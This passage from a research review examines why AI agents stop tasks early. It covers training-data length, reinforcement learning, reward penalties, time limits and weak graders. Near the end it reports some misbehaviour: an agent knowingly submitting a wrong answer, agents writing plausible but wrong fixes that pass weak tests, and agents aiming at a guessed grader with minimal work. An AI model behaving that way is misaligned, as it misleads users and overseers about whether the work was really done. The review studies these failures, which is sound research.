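| RST | 10.8 | 17 turns | 327,200 | Qwen3.5-27B | 49.4% |
| TermiGen | 10.8 | 20 turns | 3,300 | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 19.3% |
| CalibForge | 12.2 | 22 turns | 5,400 | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 47.6% |
| TerminalTraj | 12.6 | 26 turns | 50,700 | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 22.0% |
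| CLI-Gym | 15.6 | 30 turns | 48,300 | Qwen3-32B | 19.5% |
| TerminalHorizon | 52.8 | 98 turns | 2,852 | Qwen3.5-27B | 55.8% |

The scores depend heavily on the starting model. Qwen3.5-27B scored 41.6% before any of this training, well above the trained versions of the older models. Longer tasks also did not always produce a better agent. Of the two listed models that started from Qwen3-32B, the one trained on Terminal-Lego's short tasks scored higher than the one trained on CLI-Gym, whose tasks took over three times as many turns. However, the two models used different harnesses, and the original training runs may have differed in length from the ones in the table, because Zou and colleagues measured length with a teacher they chose themselves.

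The most useful comparison is with RST, because both models started from Qwen3.5-27B and used the same harness. The RST model was trained on about 327,000 trajectories of around 11 turns, or roughly 3.5 million turns, if its original runs were as long as those in the table. TerminalHorizon used about 150,000 turns and scored 6.4 percentage points higher, so more training text does not explain its advantage. The two collections also differ in their tasks and filters, and possibly in their teachers, any of which could explain the gap.

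The trained model improved on all 12 benchmarks that Zou and colleagues tried. Its success rate rose from 5.5% to 17.2% on business automation tasks and from 20.5% to 31.8% on simulated customer services such as food delivery and travel. It also improved on mathematics problems that need only one answer, rising from 86.7% to 93.3% on a 2025 competition with 30 problems, for example. That gain is only two problems, but persistence with tools can't explain it. The model probably learned some of its teacher's general problem-solving skill as well as its working habits.

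#### Four research tasks with a 12-hour limit

Zou and colleagues also gave the original and trained models four research tasks, each with a 12-hour limit. The original model ended its run on its own before the limit in all four, while the trained model used the full time.

| Task | Original model: time used | Original model: score | Trained model: score after 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining 3D scans | 12.1 minutes | 21.93 | 48.96 |
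| Estimating friction on the seabed | 1.12 hours | 27.41 | 48.15 |
| Playing the puzzle game 2048 | 1.28 hours | 37.54 | 45.25 |
| Routing a warehouse robot | 11.42 hours | 14.63 | 39.72 |

Of the evidence in the three studies, this is the most direct that agents choose to stop with time left. But each model was run only once on each task, and the agents' reasons for stopping matter as much as when they stopped.

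In the shortest run, the agent had to combine overlapping 3D scans into a complete scene. The original model kept only points close to the first scan, then checked the result against that same scan. It scored high on this test, called the result excellent, and submitted it. The trained model at first scored even higher in a similar way, but then tested whether its score reflected anything beyond copying the first scan. It left out one scan at a time, found that its reconstruction missed surfaces visible in the omitted scan, and changed its method. The original model may have stopped early out of habit, but its behavior also fits the explanation that agents fail to notice that work remains.

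The robot task shows that the original model could already work for a long time, since it kept going for 11.42 hours. At one point it averaged 286 button presses per puzzle, close to the trained model's final 281. Later changes removed the technique behind this result, and the version it submitted averaged 466. Keeping better records would have helped it more than using the remaining 35 minutes.

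The trained model used all 12 hours, but these tasks reward improvement right up to the deadline, so an agent that never stops by choice does well on them. Using the full time therefore doesn't show that the model had learned when to stop. Zou and colleagues would need tasks with a clear finish, or tasks where extra changes do harm, to find out whether their model keeps working too long.

### What else changes with length

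A stronger teacher can produce a weaker student. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) compares students that learned from different teachers. GPT-5.3-Codex was the strongest teacher on the benchmarks but produced the weakest student, which scored about five percentage points lower on Terminal-Bench 2.0 than GLM-4.7's student. If a study compares long runs from one teacher with short runs from another, the difference between the teachers could therefore make long runs look better or worse for training than they are. Dang and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same teacher and the same trajectories throughout.

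Dang and colleagues did not hold the amount of training constant. Their 16K agent learned from more text than the 4K agent, and its training took five times as long. Cutting the trajectories may also have done some damage. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) describes student models that learned to use websites from trajectories with complete, shortened or missing reasoning. Their success rate was 41.5% with complete reasoning and 33.6% with none. It fell to 31.0% when each passage of reasoning was cut at 500 characters and 26.8% when it was cut at 250, possibly because the models learned to break off in mid-thought. The damage should be smaller in Dang and colleagues' experiment, where a cut could interrupt only one action per trajectory, but the 4K agent would have seen the most such interruptions.

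Long trajectories can also teach a model to use long records. *TrajLong* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turned trajectories into exercises, such as working out what a file contained after a series of edits. A model trained on these exercises did better than one trained on the same number of tokens of ordinary trajectories, after both received the same fine-tuning. This fits the missing-memory account, because the exercises trained the model to find and combine earlier information but did not demonstrate when to stop.

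Longer runs tend to contain more of the behaviour that developers want, such as inspecting files, noticing errors and revising a plan. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) reports that, for the same amount of data, trajectories with more inspection of the computer's state produced better student models. Hiding the results of those inspections made the student models much worse. The study also suggests that a run can teach good working methods even if it fails. SearchArt mentions noisy or insufficient supervision, rather than short examples as such, as a possible cause of premature answers.

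Short demonstrations can work well if they show the right behaviour, as Luo and colleagues found when they trained on final checks and repairs. There may still be a minimum useful length. *OpenThoughts-Agent* compared several filters and got the best results by keeping runs of at least five turns, ahead of filters based on timeouts and on the use of sub-agents. But this filter excludes only the shortest runs, so the result is little evidence of whether 50 turns are better than 15.

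### An experiment that would separate length from the rest

A fairer test would use one teacher, one student model and the same total amount of training text, and would vary how that text is arranged. For example, a researcher could build four training sets of 50,000 turns each:

| Training set | What it tests |
|---|---|
| A. 10,000 complete runs of 5 turns | The effect of short demonstrations |
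| B. 1,000 complete runs of 50 turns | The effect of long, connected work |
| C. The runs from A joined into 1,000 records of ten unrelated tasks, with one stop action at the end of each | The effect of long records and rare stops, without connected work |
| D. 10,000 runs of 5 turns, chosen to contain as many checks and recoveries as B | The effect of good working habits, without length |

If agents trained on C stop early less often than those trained on A, they have probably learned from how rarely the stop action appears, as the stopping-probability argument predicts. If D works as well as B, the checks and recoveries matter more than the length. If only B helps, agents need to see long work in which later steps depend on earlier ones. The researcher would have to train several copies on each set and count how often they stop with required work unfinished and budget left. The test tasks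 should include some that are easy to finish and some where further changes do harm, so that an agent can't do well by never stopping.

*The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) describes training data with some of these controls. Its planning tasks are artificial, and its training sets mix short, medium and long tasks in chosen proportions. In one series, however, the longer tasks are added to the short ones rather than replacing any. The set with only short tasks has 645,300 examples, while the set with all three lengths has 1,078,200 and twice as much output text. Any difference between models trained on those two sets could therefore come from task length or from the amount of training.

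Testing the full short-data hypothesis would also require human demonstrators. Researchers could give two comparable groups of people the same tasks, allow one group ten minutes and the other a full day, and record everything they did. They could then train models on equal amounts of text from each group. If the two sets of models stopped early equally often, the time contractors had for each task would not be the cause, even if the length of synthetic trajectories did matter.

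## Long reasoning after reinforcement learning

Many current models write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer a hard question. They try an approach, check it, and start again if it fails. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the best-documented early model of this kind, learned to do this without demonstrations. It practised on questions with checkable answers, and reinforcement learning made its successful attempts more likely. This is the most serious objection to the short-data hypothesis, because it suggests that short demonstrations don't limit how long a model can work and that later training can remove any habit they leave.

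### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had been pretrained but not fine-tuned. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain that they skipped supervised fine-tuning because human ways of reasoning might limit what the model would try. They argue that human answers often leave out reflection and checking. They therefore agree with part of the hypothesis, even though their work is the main counterexample to it.

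Each training step had five parts:

1. The model received 32 questions in areas such as mathematics and coding.
2. It wrote 16 answers to each question, with the reasoning first and the result at the end. Random sampling made the 16 answers differ.
3. A program rewarded each answer for a correct result and for following the format. It did not judge the reasoning or reward length.
4. The program compared each answer's reward with the average for the same question.
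5. Training raised the probability of the tokens in above-average answers and lowered it for the rest, with limits on how far one update could move the model.

This method is called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). If the rewards for one question are r₁ to r₁₆, the "advantage" of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Suppose four of the 16 answers are correct and get a reward of 1, and the others get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that question.

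Reinforcement learning also changes the probability of the token that ends the reasoning. If answers that stop after one attempt are wrong more often than answers that go on to check, training makes stopping at that point less likely. The model can learn this without being shown long answers, but it has to produce some longer, successful ones by chance.

Over 10,400 steps, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also became much longer. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared the base model with R1-Zero on 500 mathematics questions. Correct answers grew from 621 to 4,965 characters on average, and incorrect ones from 1,039 to 8,206. At the typing speed assumed earlier, a contractor would need about 40 minutes to write an average correct answer from R1-Zero, compared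 with two to four minutes for one of InstructGPT's demonstrations.

The limit on answer length also mattered. It was 32,768 tokens until step 8,200, when the team doubled it, and both length and accuracy then jumped. Guo and colleagues counted ten words associated with reflection, such as "mistake", "verify" and "wait", and found five to seven times as many as at the start. "Wait" became common only after about step 8,000, close to when the limit changed. If the answers they counted grew about as much as those in the 500-question comparison, reflective words did not become more frequent per page, and the model may have done more of everything, including checking.

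### What the base model already had

Even before reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-V3-Base reflected on its work in some answers when Liu and colleagues ran it on the 500 questions. One answer included "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." R1-Zero reflected more often. The researchers took questions on which it sometimes reflected and sampled 100 answers to each. On nearly half of these questions, the answers with reflection were no more accurate than those without.

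Pretraining is the likely source. Guo and colleagues say that the base model was trained on text from web pages and e-books that contained a lot of mathematics and code, and so many examples of reasoning. The text therefore included examples of people changing their minds halfway through a problem, though they weren't written as demonstrations and probably weren't as long as R1-Zero's reasoning. Some of the web pages also contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

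Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, tested whether these beginnings matter. They trained two small base models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example, a player can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models played poorly at first. After identical reinforcement learning, Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama only 30%. Before this training, Qwen had often checked its results and abandoned failing approaches, while Llama rarely had.

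The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on a small set of worked games that included such behaviour, especially backtracking, and repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama now matched or exceeded Qwen. It did equally well when every worked game ended in a wrong answer, so it had learned how to work through a problem rather than the solutions themselves. Further pretraining on mathematical web text selected for checking and backtracking also brought Llama level with Qwen. The researchers found both behaviours infrequent in ordinary mathematical web text, which supports Newman's complaint that models are mostly trained on finished work.

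Two of their control experiments are even more relevant here because they primed models with worked games that contained no useful reasoning. One left the reasoning blank, and the other replaced it with meaningless filler to match the length of the useful examples. After reinforcement learning, models primed in either way reached only about 30% to 35%. The blank examples also harmed Qwen, which stopped using the behaviours that had helped it. A little fine-tuning on answers without visible reasoning had changed the model's behaviour in a way that 250 steps of reinforcement learning did not reverse.

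This is the best direct evidence that later training does not erase habits from demonstrations, but it comes from only one game and two small models. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for about 40 times as many steps as those models, but R1-Zero can't settle the question because DeepSeek never trained it on short demonstrations first.

The failure of the filler also suggests, like Luo and colleagues' results for agents, that length alone is not what makes demonstrations useful.

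### Length bias in the update rule

Some of the growth in answer length may come from a quirk in the arithmetic. In the common form of GRPO, training maximises

(1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ min[ρᵢₜAᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ]

Here G is the number of answers to a question, |oᵢ| is the length of answer i in tokens, and ρᵢₜ is the new probability of its token t divided by the old one. The "clip" term limits how far one update can move a token's probability. The division by |oᵢ| is the important part because it spreads an answer's advantage, Aᵢ, over all its tokens. At the start of an update, each token has a weight of about Aᵢ/|oᵢ|.

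With the advantages from the earlier example, the weights are:

| Answer | Length | Weight of each token |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 500 tokens | +0.0035 |
| Correct | 5,000 tokens | +0.00035 |
| Wrong | 500 tokens | −0.0012 |
| Wrong | 5,000 tokens | −0.00012 |

A long wrong answer gets only a tenth of the penalty per token that a short one gets. Training therefore makes the token that ends a short wrong answer much less likely, but barely changes the likelihood of the token that ends a long one. Over time, the model learns to give short answers when it is right and long answers when it is wrong. Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in all five open-source implementations they checked of PPO, a related method whose formula does not include it.

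They then trained a small Qwen model with ordinary GRPO, which has the bias, and with their corrected version, Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by length or by the standard deviation. Answers got longer under both methods as the model improved. When improvement slowed, answers kept getting longer under ordinary GRPO but largely stopped growing under Dr. GRPO. The Dr. GRPO model solved problems about as well, and its wrong answers were much shorter. The bias therefore caused only part of the lengthening.

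The bias may matter less in other settings. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that correct and incorrect answers usually balance each other in GRPO, so the bias does not affect training much, and that it has a larger effect in GSPO, a related method.

It is also unclear how much the bias affected R1-Zero, because the formula in *DeepSeek-R1* does not divide by length. Even if the actual training did divide by length, the bias would have pushed correct answers to be shorter, and R1-Zero's became eight times as long. A tendency to ramble could have spread from wrong answers to right ones, since a model often can't detect whether the answer it is writing is wrong, but the rise in accuracy is too large for rambling to explain.

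### A thousand long examples, or none

Imitation can produce a similar change with very little data. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a finished chat model, on 1,000 questions paired with long reasoning written by one of Google's models. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 27% to 50%. They had chosen the questions for difficulty, variety and quality. When they instead chose the 1,000 with the longest reasoning, the score was only 33%. The gap is only five problems on a 30-problem exam, but it is another sign that length alone is not enough.

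The same team also kept the model from stopping by replacing its end-of-reasoning marker with the word "Wait". This raised the AIME score to 57%. The model had been stopping while it could still correct some of its answers, as the default version of the hypothesis would predict.

In the first version of *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained the same chat model on 817 carefully chosen examples, which raised its AIME score from 16.5% to 57%. Training it instead on 100,000 worked solutions from an existing collection lowered its score to 6.5%. The collection differed from the 817 examples in quality as well as length. The researchers argue that the model had already learned most of the necessary knowledge in pretraining, and that a few good examples showed it how to use that knowledge.

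These results partly weaken the objection based on R1-Zero, because they show that demonstrations can set how long a model reasons and that a small number of them can change the habits of a finished chat model. But a model wrote the long reasoning in *s1*, so the results don't show that contractors' working hours explain why agents stop early.

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to write at length without long demonstrations. In *LongWriter-Zero*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025) returned to the problem of models that stop at around 2,000 words. They trained a base model, Qwen2.5-32B, with GRPO and gave it no long articles to imitate. Separate graders scored each text's length, writing quality and structure. The model learned to write texts many thousands of words long and did better than the same base model fine-tuned on long examples.

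LongWriter-Zero is a more direct counterexample than R1-Zero because it removes the length limit that short fine-tuning data had produced in the earlier writing experiments. However, it started from a base model that had not learned the limit from a chat dataset. Its graders also explicitly rewarded it for meeting a length target, whereas R1-Zero's answers grew longer because long answers were more often right. The researchers got their best results after further pretraining on long texts such as books.

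### From long thinking to long acting

An agent can think for 5,000 words and then take one step, so long reasoning doesn't guarantee a long run.

*Thinking vs. Doing* (Shen, Bai and colleagues, 2025) compared longer thinking with longer acting on web tasks such as updating an address in an online shop. The agent, based on Gemma 3 12B, could take up to 30 steps and succeeded on about 23% of the tasks. When the software prompted it to think again each time it declared a task complete, it changed its action about a quarter of the time, and success rose to at least 28%. In one run, the agent noticed that it had only found the address it was supposed to change.

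Asking the agent to think longer before each step helped less. The agent changed its action only 15% of the time, mostly by reordering parts of the task, and its success rate levelled off at about 26%. When repeatedly asked to check, it also sometimes replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

The researchers then trained agents with a simple form of reinforcement learning. An agent attempted tasks within a step limit, a grader picked out the successful runs, and the agent learned to imitate them. With a limit of five steps, the agent improved quickly and then got worse. In testing, it could take 30 steps but often stopped too early. It had learned from no human demonstrations, but every run it imitated had ended within five steps because of the training limit. This is the clearest case of short training runs causing agents to stop too early.

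On a separate set of tasks on real websites, a limit of 30 steps helped only when training started with a lower limit. The untrained model succeeded 55.8% of the time. An agent trained with a limit of 10 steps reached 59.1% and used fewer steps as training went on. An agent trained with a limit of 30 from the start wandered and fell to 45.2%. The best agent reached 64.8% after training that started with a limit of 10 and raised it to 30. Its runs got shorter at first and then longer, and it learned to go back and search again when stuck.

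As this agent took more steps, it wrote less reasoning at each one, so a model that has learned to reason at length has not necessarily learned to keep acting. The agent also submitted work it knew was wrong. When asked for a software project created in 2022, it found one from 2021, noted that this did not meet the criteria, and gave it as the answer anyway.

### How reinforcement learning changes the number of turns

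Later work on coding agents shows no consistent trend in run length. *SWE-Master* (2026) compares an agent after fine-tuning with the same agent after reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned agent tended to submit its work earlier, while many runs of the reinforcement-learned agent lasted 120 to 140 turns, near the limit. The reinforcement-learned agent also ran more tests and made more edits. In *SWE-MILE* (2026), runs grew longer under all four reward schemes, and grew most when only the final result counted. *SWE-MILE* attributes this growth mainly to later training concentrating on harder tasks, so it doesn't necessarily reflect a change in the agent's habits.

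In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), the agent solved more tasks in fewer steps after reinforcement learning. The median run fell from 150 to 98 steps on one set of software tasks and from 102 to 78 on another. Before this training, most of the agent's failed runs came close to succeeding. On the first set, the median failed run passed 86% of the tests for the requested change. In some cases the agent had built most of a feature but left out a required detail.

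The agent had therefore worked longer and left more undone, so turn counts alone can't distinguish the short-data hypothesis from competing explanations.

Reinforcement learning also doesn't guarantee that an agent will persist. *ZipRL* (2026) reports that comparison agents averaged only 2.1 to 6.0 turns per run on a hard research benchmark, while its own agent averaged 13.8. The comparison agents included Search-R1, which learned to search through reinforcement learning. The short runs could reflect too little searching or more text than the agents could handle, so they aren't clearly a matter of habit. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) lists other problems that researchers have seen in such training, including empty turns and reduced exploration. Some rewards are also designed to make runs shorter.

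*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares models before and after reinforcement learning under different turn limits. The trained models were much better when allowed many turns, but their advantage shrank or disappeared when they were allowed only a few.

To find out why, the researchers put a small Qwen model and its trained version in identical situations, in a coding task and in a game about crossing a frozen lake. The trained version chose the better next action in only 46.8% of the coding situations and 42.8% of the game situations, but after a deliberate mistake it did so in 67.3% and 65.7%. It was also more likely to succeed after a mistake, finishing the coding task 38.5% of the time, compared with 22.9% before training, and the game 51.3% of the time, compared with 38.6%.

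Dang and colleagues thought their agents had gained the same ability to recover from errors from longer demonstrations. An agent can apparently learn it from rewards too, without demonstrations to imitate.

Zhu and colleagues also compared how likely each model was to produce the same runs. The untrained model gave the trained model's individual actions only slightly lower probability than its own. But small differences between the models at each turn compounded, making a whole successful run vastly more probable under the trained model. The untrained model could produce most of the individual actions but would almost never have produced them in that order. This makes the two versions of the hypothesis harder to separate, since a model that can take every step may still be unable, in practice, to complete the job.

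### Time horizons

The best-known measure of how long a task models can handle comes from METR. METR has skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the tasks to a model and estimates how its success rate falls as the human time rises. In METR's usual method, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

p = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

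where β sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon.

In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. Twenty-seven hours is more than three working days, and hundreds of times as long as contractors spent on a typical demonstration for InstructGPT.

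The number refers to how long a task takes a human, so a model might finish a 27-hour task in one hour. The number is also the task length at which the model fails half the time. If β were 0.86, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed at least 80% of the time only on tasks of up to about five and a half hours.

The ceiling version, in which models inherit a fixed limit from minute-long examples, can't explain how much horizons have grown. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimates as about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, four minutes for GPT-4, and 40 minutes for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The first two are close to the time people spent writing demonstrations for early chat models, which seems to support the ceiling version. But weaker models also made more mistakes and knew less, so the match may be a coincidence. Horizons then grew far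 beyond that range in under three years.

The exact figures are uncertain. When METR (2026) changed its set of tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. As Lee points out, such tests also use clear, self-contained tasks whose results are easy to check. METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents do substantially worse when graders judge the work as a whole instead of running an automatic check. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that the horizon on everyday work is much shorter and has grown more slowly.

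These criticisms matter more for premature completion than for the ceiling version. A model with a 27-hour horizon can sustain long work when the goal is explicit, but it may still stop early when it has to work out what counts as finished, as agents did with the patients' cases in *BABA-Bench*.

### What survives of each version

The ceiling version predicted that changing the reward would achieve little. R1-Zero and LongWriter-Zero contradict this, and current time horizons rule out any general limit set by minute-long demonstrations. The Countdown experiments support a narrower version, that reinforcement learning can strengthen a successful behaviour only if the model already shows some of it. Llama gained little from reinforcement learning until it had been trained on some examples of backtracking. Such behaviour can come from pretraining text or a small set of examples written by another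 model, so it doesn't require hours of paid human work.

The default version fits the evidence better. Adding "Wait" and asking an agent to check again both improved results without any training, so these models were stopping when they could have done more. Qwen lost useful habits after training on empty reasoning, which shows that demonstrations can leave a default that some reinforcement learning doesn't remove. But agents that practised with a five-step limit learned to stop early without any human demonstrations. A short default can therefore come from reinforcement learning itself, and finding one in a current agent is weak evidence of who wrote its training data.

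The evidence against short training data as a lasting cause is strongest for one-shot answers, at least on problems with checkable results, because R1-Zero learned to check and revise before answering. Agents can also learn from rewards to keep working instead of stopping early, but they don't always learn this. The evidence has almost no bearing on clarifying questions, because these exercises gave the model a complete question and nobody to ask.

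## Rewards that favour stopping early

Reinforcement learning taught R1-Zero to keep working on a problem, but it can also teach an agent to stop early, even if the agent has never seen a short demonstration. If an hour of work scores no better than ten minutes, training doesn't reward the agent for continuing, and if the extra time lowers the score, training teaches it to stop.

### When twenty more turns pay off

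Agents often get a single reward, given when the run ends. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes this setup formally. Suppose a pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0, and an agent's work would pass the grader's check with probability 0.6 now and 0.8 after 20 more turns. The agent then does better by continuing, because its expected reward rises from 0.6 to 0.8.

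Long runs are expensive, so some developers charge for time. One way is to subtract a cost, c, for every turn. The 20 turns then pay only if

0.8 − 20c > 0.6

so c must be below 0.01. Another way is a discount factor, γ, a number just below 1 that multiplies the reward once for every turn the agent takes to earn it. The 20 turns then pay only if

0.8 × γ²⁰ > 0.6

so γ must be above about 0.986.

| Charge for time | Expected reward for stopping now | Expected reward after 20 more turns | Better choice |
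|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.80 | Continue |
| 0.005 per turn | 0.60 | 0.70 | Continue |
| 0.02 per turn | 0.60 | 0.40 | Stop |
| Discount factor of 0.995 | 0.60 | 0.72 | Continue |
| Discount factor of 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.29 | Stop |

Training favours the better stopping point without the agent doing this arithmetic. Attempts that stop there get a higher reward on average, and training makes the choices in those attempts more likely.

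Some published rewards penalise extra steps enough that stopping early can have the higher expected reward. In *Bench2Robust* (2026), the reward for a successful run falls by 0.02 for each step after the twelfth, to a minimum of 0.3. If the agent in the example had reached step 12, its expected reward would be 0.6 for stopping and 0.48 for continuing, ignoring a small credit for partly finished work.

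Penalties do the most damage on hard tasks. If each turn carries a penalty of 0.01 and passing earns a reward of 1, an agent with no chance of passing now and a 10% chance after 20 more turns does best to give up at once, because continuing would add 0.2 in penalties and only 0.1 in expected reward. *RLVP* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which agents trained only on penalties ended up never succeeding.

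GRPO, the method that DeepSeek used, can let a tiny length penalty decide which attempts training favours, because it rescales the differences between their scores. If all 16 attempts at a task pass, their scores differ only by the penalty, so even 0.0001 per turn is enough to favour the shortest. If all 16 fail, the attempt that stopped first gets the best score. *FrogNano* (2026) describes a coding agent whose training avoids both problems. The reward penalises length only when an attempt succeeds, and training skips any task on which every attempt had the same result before the penalty.

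### Nearly finished and barely started

A reward given only at the end may do little to discourage stopping early, though it doesn't favour it. *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to move a wake-up alarm earlier and disable all the others. One attempt reads the list of alarms and declares the task complete. Another moves the wake-up alarm and turns off the gym alarm, but leaves the work alarm on. Both get zero reward, so when other attempts at the task succeed, training discourages the nearly finished attempt as strongly as the one that changed nothing.

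Ma and colleagues instead ran the task's checks after every turn during training and rewarded each turn for the progress it made. On tasks involving several apps, this raised their smallest model's success rate to 71.5%, from 66.3% with ordinary GRPO. Adding each run's final progress to its total score did not reliably help, so the timing of the reward mattered.

*CrossEnv* (2026) also rewards agents mainly for progress. It adds a bonus of at most 0.05 for finishing in fewer turns, but only when the whole task is complete, so an agent can't earn the bonus by quitting.

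### Experiments with charges for time

In *Mitigating the Length-Scaling Tax with Online Distillation* (2026), a length penalty cut the average run on a set of hard search questions from 5.41 to 4.66 turns and the success rate from 29.5% to 22.6%. The agent also wrote less text, so some of the loss may come from less reasoning rather than fewer searches. In *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), a constant length penalty on an agent that judges code cut the median run from 10 turns to 7 and the success rate from 62.3% to 59.1%. The team settled on a penalty that applies only to long, high-scoring attempts, and only on tasks where at least a quarter of attempts share the top score. This shortened the agent's output without the same drop in success rate.

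The harm can take time to appear. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) compares four rewards, all applied to the same fine-tuned model. A bonus for using fewer rounds produced quick successes early in training, but after 1,000 training steps the agent with the bonus succeeded on 75% of unseen tasks, compared with 83% without it. With a different basic reward, the agent succeeded on 79% with the bonus and 87% without it. Success on unseen tasks had declined under all four rewards, so the bonus made an existing problem worse. Snowflake, a data company that trains coding agents, saw a similar pattern on a larger scale. Length penalties raised its agent's early peak, but the success rate then fell from 60.0% to 20.3% within 100 updates, probably not from early stopping alone.

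Discounting can have the same effect. Ma and colleagues found that a factor of 0.95 per turn shortened runs and reduced success on hard tasks. In the worked example, that factor makes at most five more turns worthwhile. With their largest model, an existing method that uses 0.95 by default scored 57.0%, compared with 75.0% for ordinary GRPO, even though the method also rewards progress. *IterResearch* (2025) uses a much milder factor of 0.995, which would make up to 57 more turns worthwhile in the example. That factor shortened actual runs by 5.7%.

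But shorter runs are often better. In *GEM* (2025), a model had to guess a number between 1 and 50 and was told after each guess whether to go higher or lower. Stronger discounting moved it towards the most efficient strategy, which is to halve the range each time. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025), discounting shortened answers to school mathematics problems by 22% for one model and 13% for another, with no significant loss of accuracy. As training went on, the medical search agent in *QuarkMedSearch* (2026) wrote less and answered more questions correctly. Shorter runs are therefore evidence of premature completion only if the agent also leaves more work undone.

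Discounting is probably not the usual cause of early stopping. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that nearly all frameworks for training language models set the discount factor to 1, so a reward counts the same however late it arrives. Length penalties are a more plausible cause, but the large laboratories rarely publish their full reward functions.

### Time limits in training

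A time limit can act as a hidden penalty for continuing. Suppose the agent in the example gets nothing if it runs into the limit, even if its work is correct. Continuing then raises its expected reward only if the chance of hitting the limit is below 25%, because 0.8 × 0.75 is 0.6, the expected reward for stopping. *FrogNano* gives half the reward to runs that solve the task but hit a limit, which raises the threshold to 50%. rLLM's *DeepSWE*, another coding agent, leaves runs that hit a limit out of training. This removes the penalty for working too long, but the agent never learns from its longest runs.

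Limits can also change which tasks a model learns from. *DLER* (2025) describes mathematical reasoning models that got no reward for answers over a length limit. On many questions, all 16 attempts ran over, so training relied mostly on easy questions with short answers. One model's answers settled at about 2,000 tokens, although the limit was 4,000. Choosing the training questions more carefully let it use more of the limit.

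Raising the turn limit during training can undo such habits. *Long-MDR* (2026) trained a research agent with a limit of 25 turns, then 50, then 75. The agent gradually learned to use the additional turns, and its performance kept improving.

Training only on successful runs also favours shorter ones. In Together AI's *CoderForge Preview*, failed runs were 18% to 28% longer than successful ones, depending on the source of the tasks. Together AI trained only on the successes, partly to encourage efficient work. Some failed runs were probably longer because their tasks were harder, in which case this selection also removes examples of long work on difficult problems.

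### Graders that check little

A weak check can leave extra work unrewarded even when there is no penalty for taking longer. For example, an agent's 20 additional turns might fix real faults but raise its chance of passing only from 0.79 to 0.80, because the tests cover so little. If passing earns a reward of 1, a penalty of 0.0005 per turn would cancel out that gain.

Weak tests are common. Snowflake checked 17,861 software tasks that had passed the usual validation. For each, an agent that could see the tests tried to write a plausible but wrong fix that passed them. It succeeded on 5,351 tasks, or 30%. One task asked for a component to be renamed throughout a Python library, but the tests only checked that the new name existed. A one-line alias passed all 20 tests without renaming anything.

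Snowflake then had an agent strengthen the tests for 4,889 tasks and trained a model on those tasks twice, once with the old tests and once with the new ones. The model trained with the stronger tests did better on separate tasks at every checkpoint, and by step 200 it had passed the best result the other model reached in 350 steps. This is good evidence that the grader alone can change how well an agent works. However, Snowflake measured correct solutions rather than early stopping, and some of the wrong fixes may have taken as long as the right ones. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* also points out that weak tests reward honest attempts that contain bugs. An agent can therefore learn to settle for incomplete work without trying to cheat.

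### Working to an imagined grader

An agent may also stop early because it expects a weak check of its work, whether or not there is one. Fu describes this in *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, drawing on recent experience of training large agents. In its reasoning, the agent would guess which tests the evaluation was likely to run. It then wrote a couple of easy tests, passed them and declared the task done without testing unusual cases or meeting the real requirement. On office tasks, it guessed roughly what the user expected and handed over something barely adequate after very few steps.

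Fu distinguishes this from reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole, for example by altering the tests. The agents Fu describes did honest work to a standard they had guessed. Fu attributes this to reward seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards.

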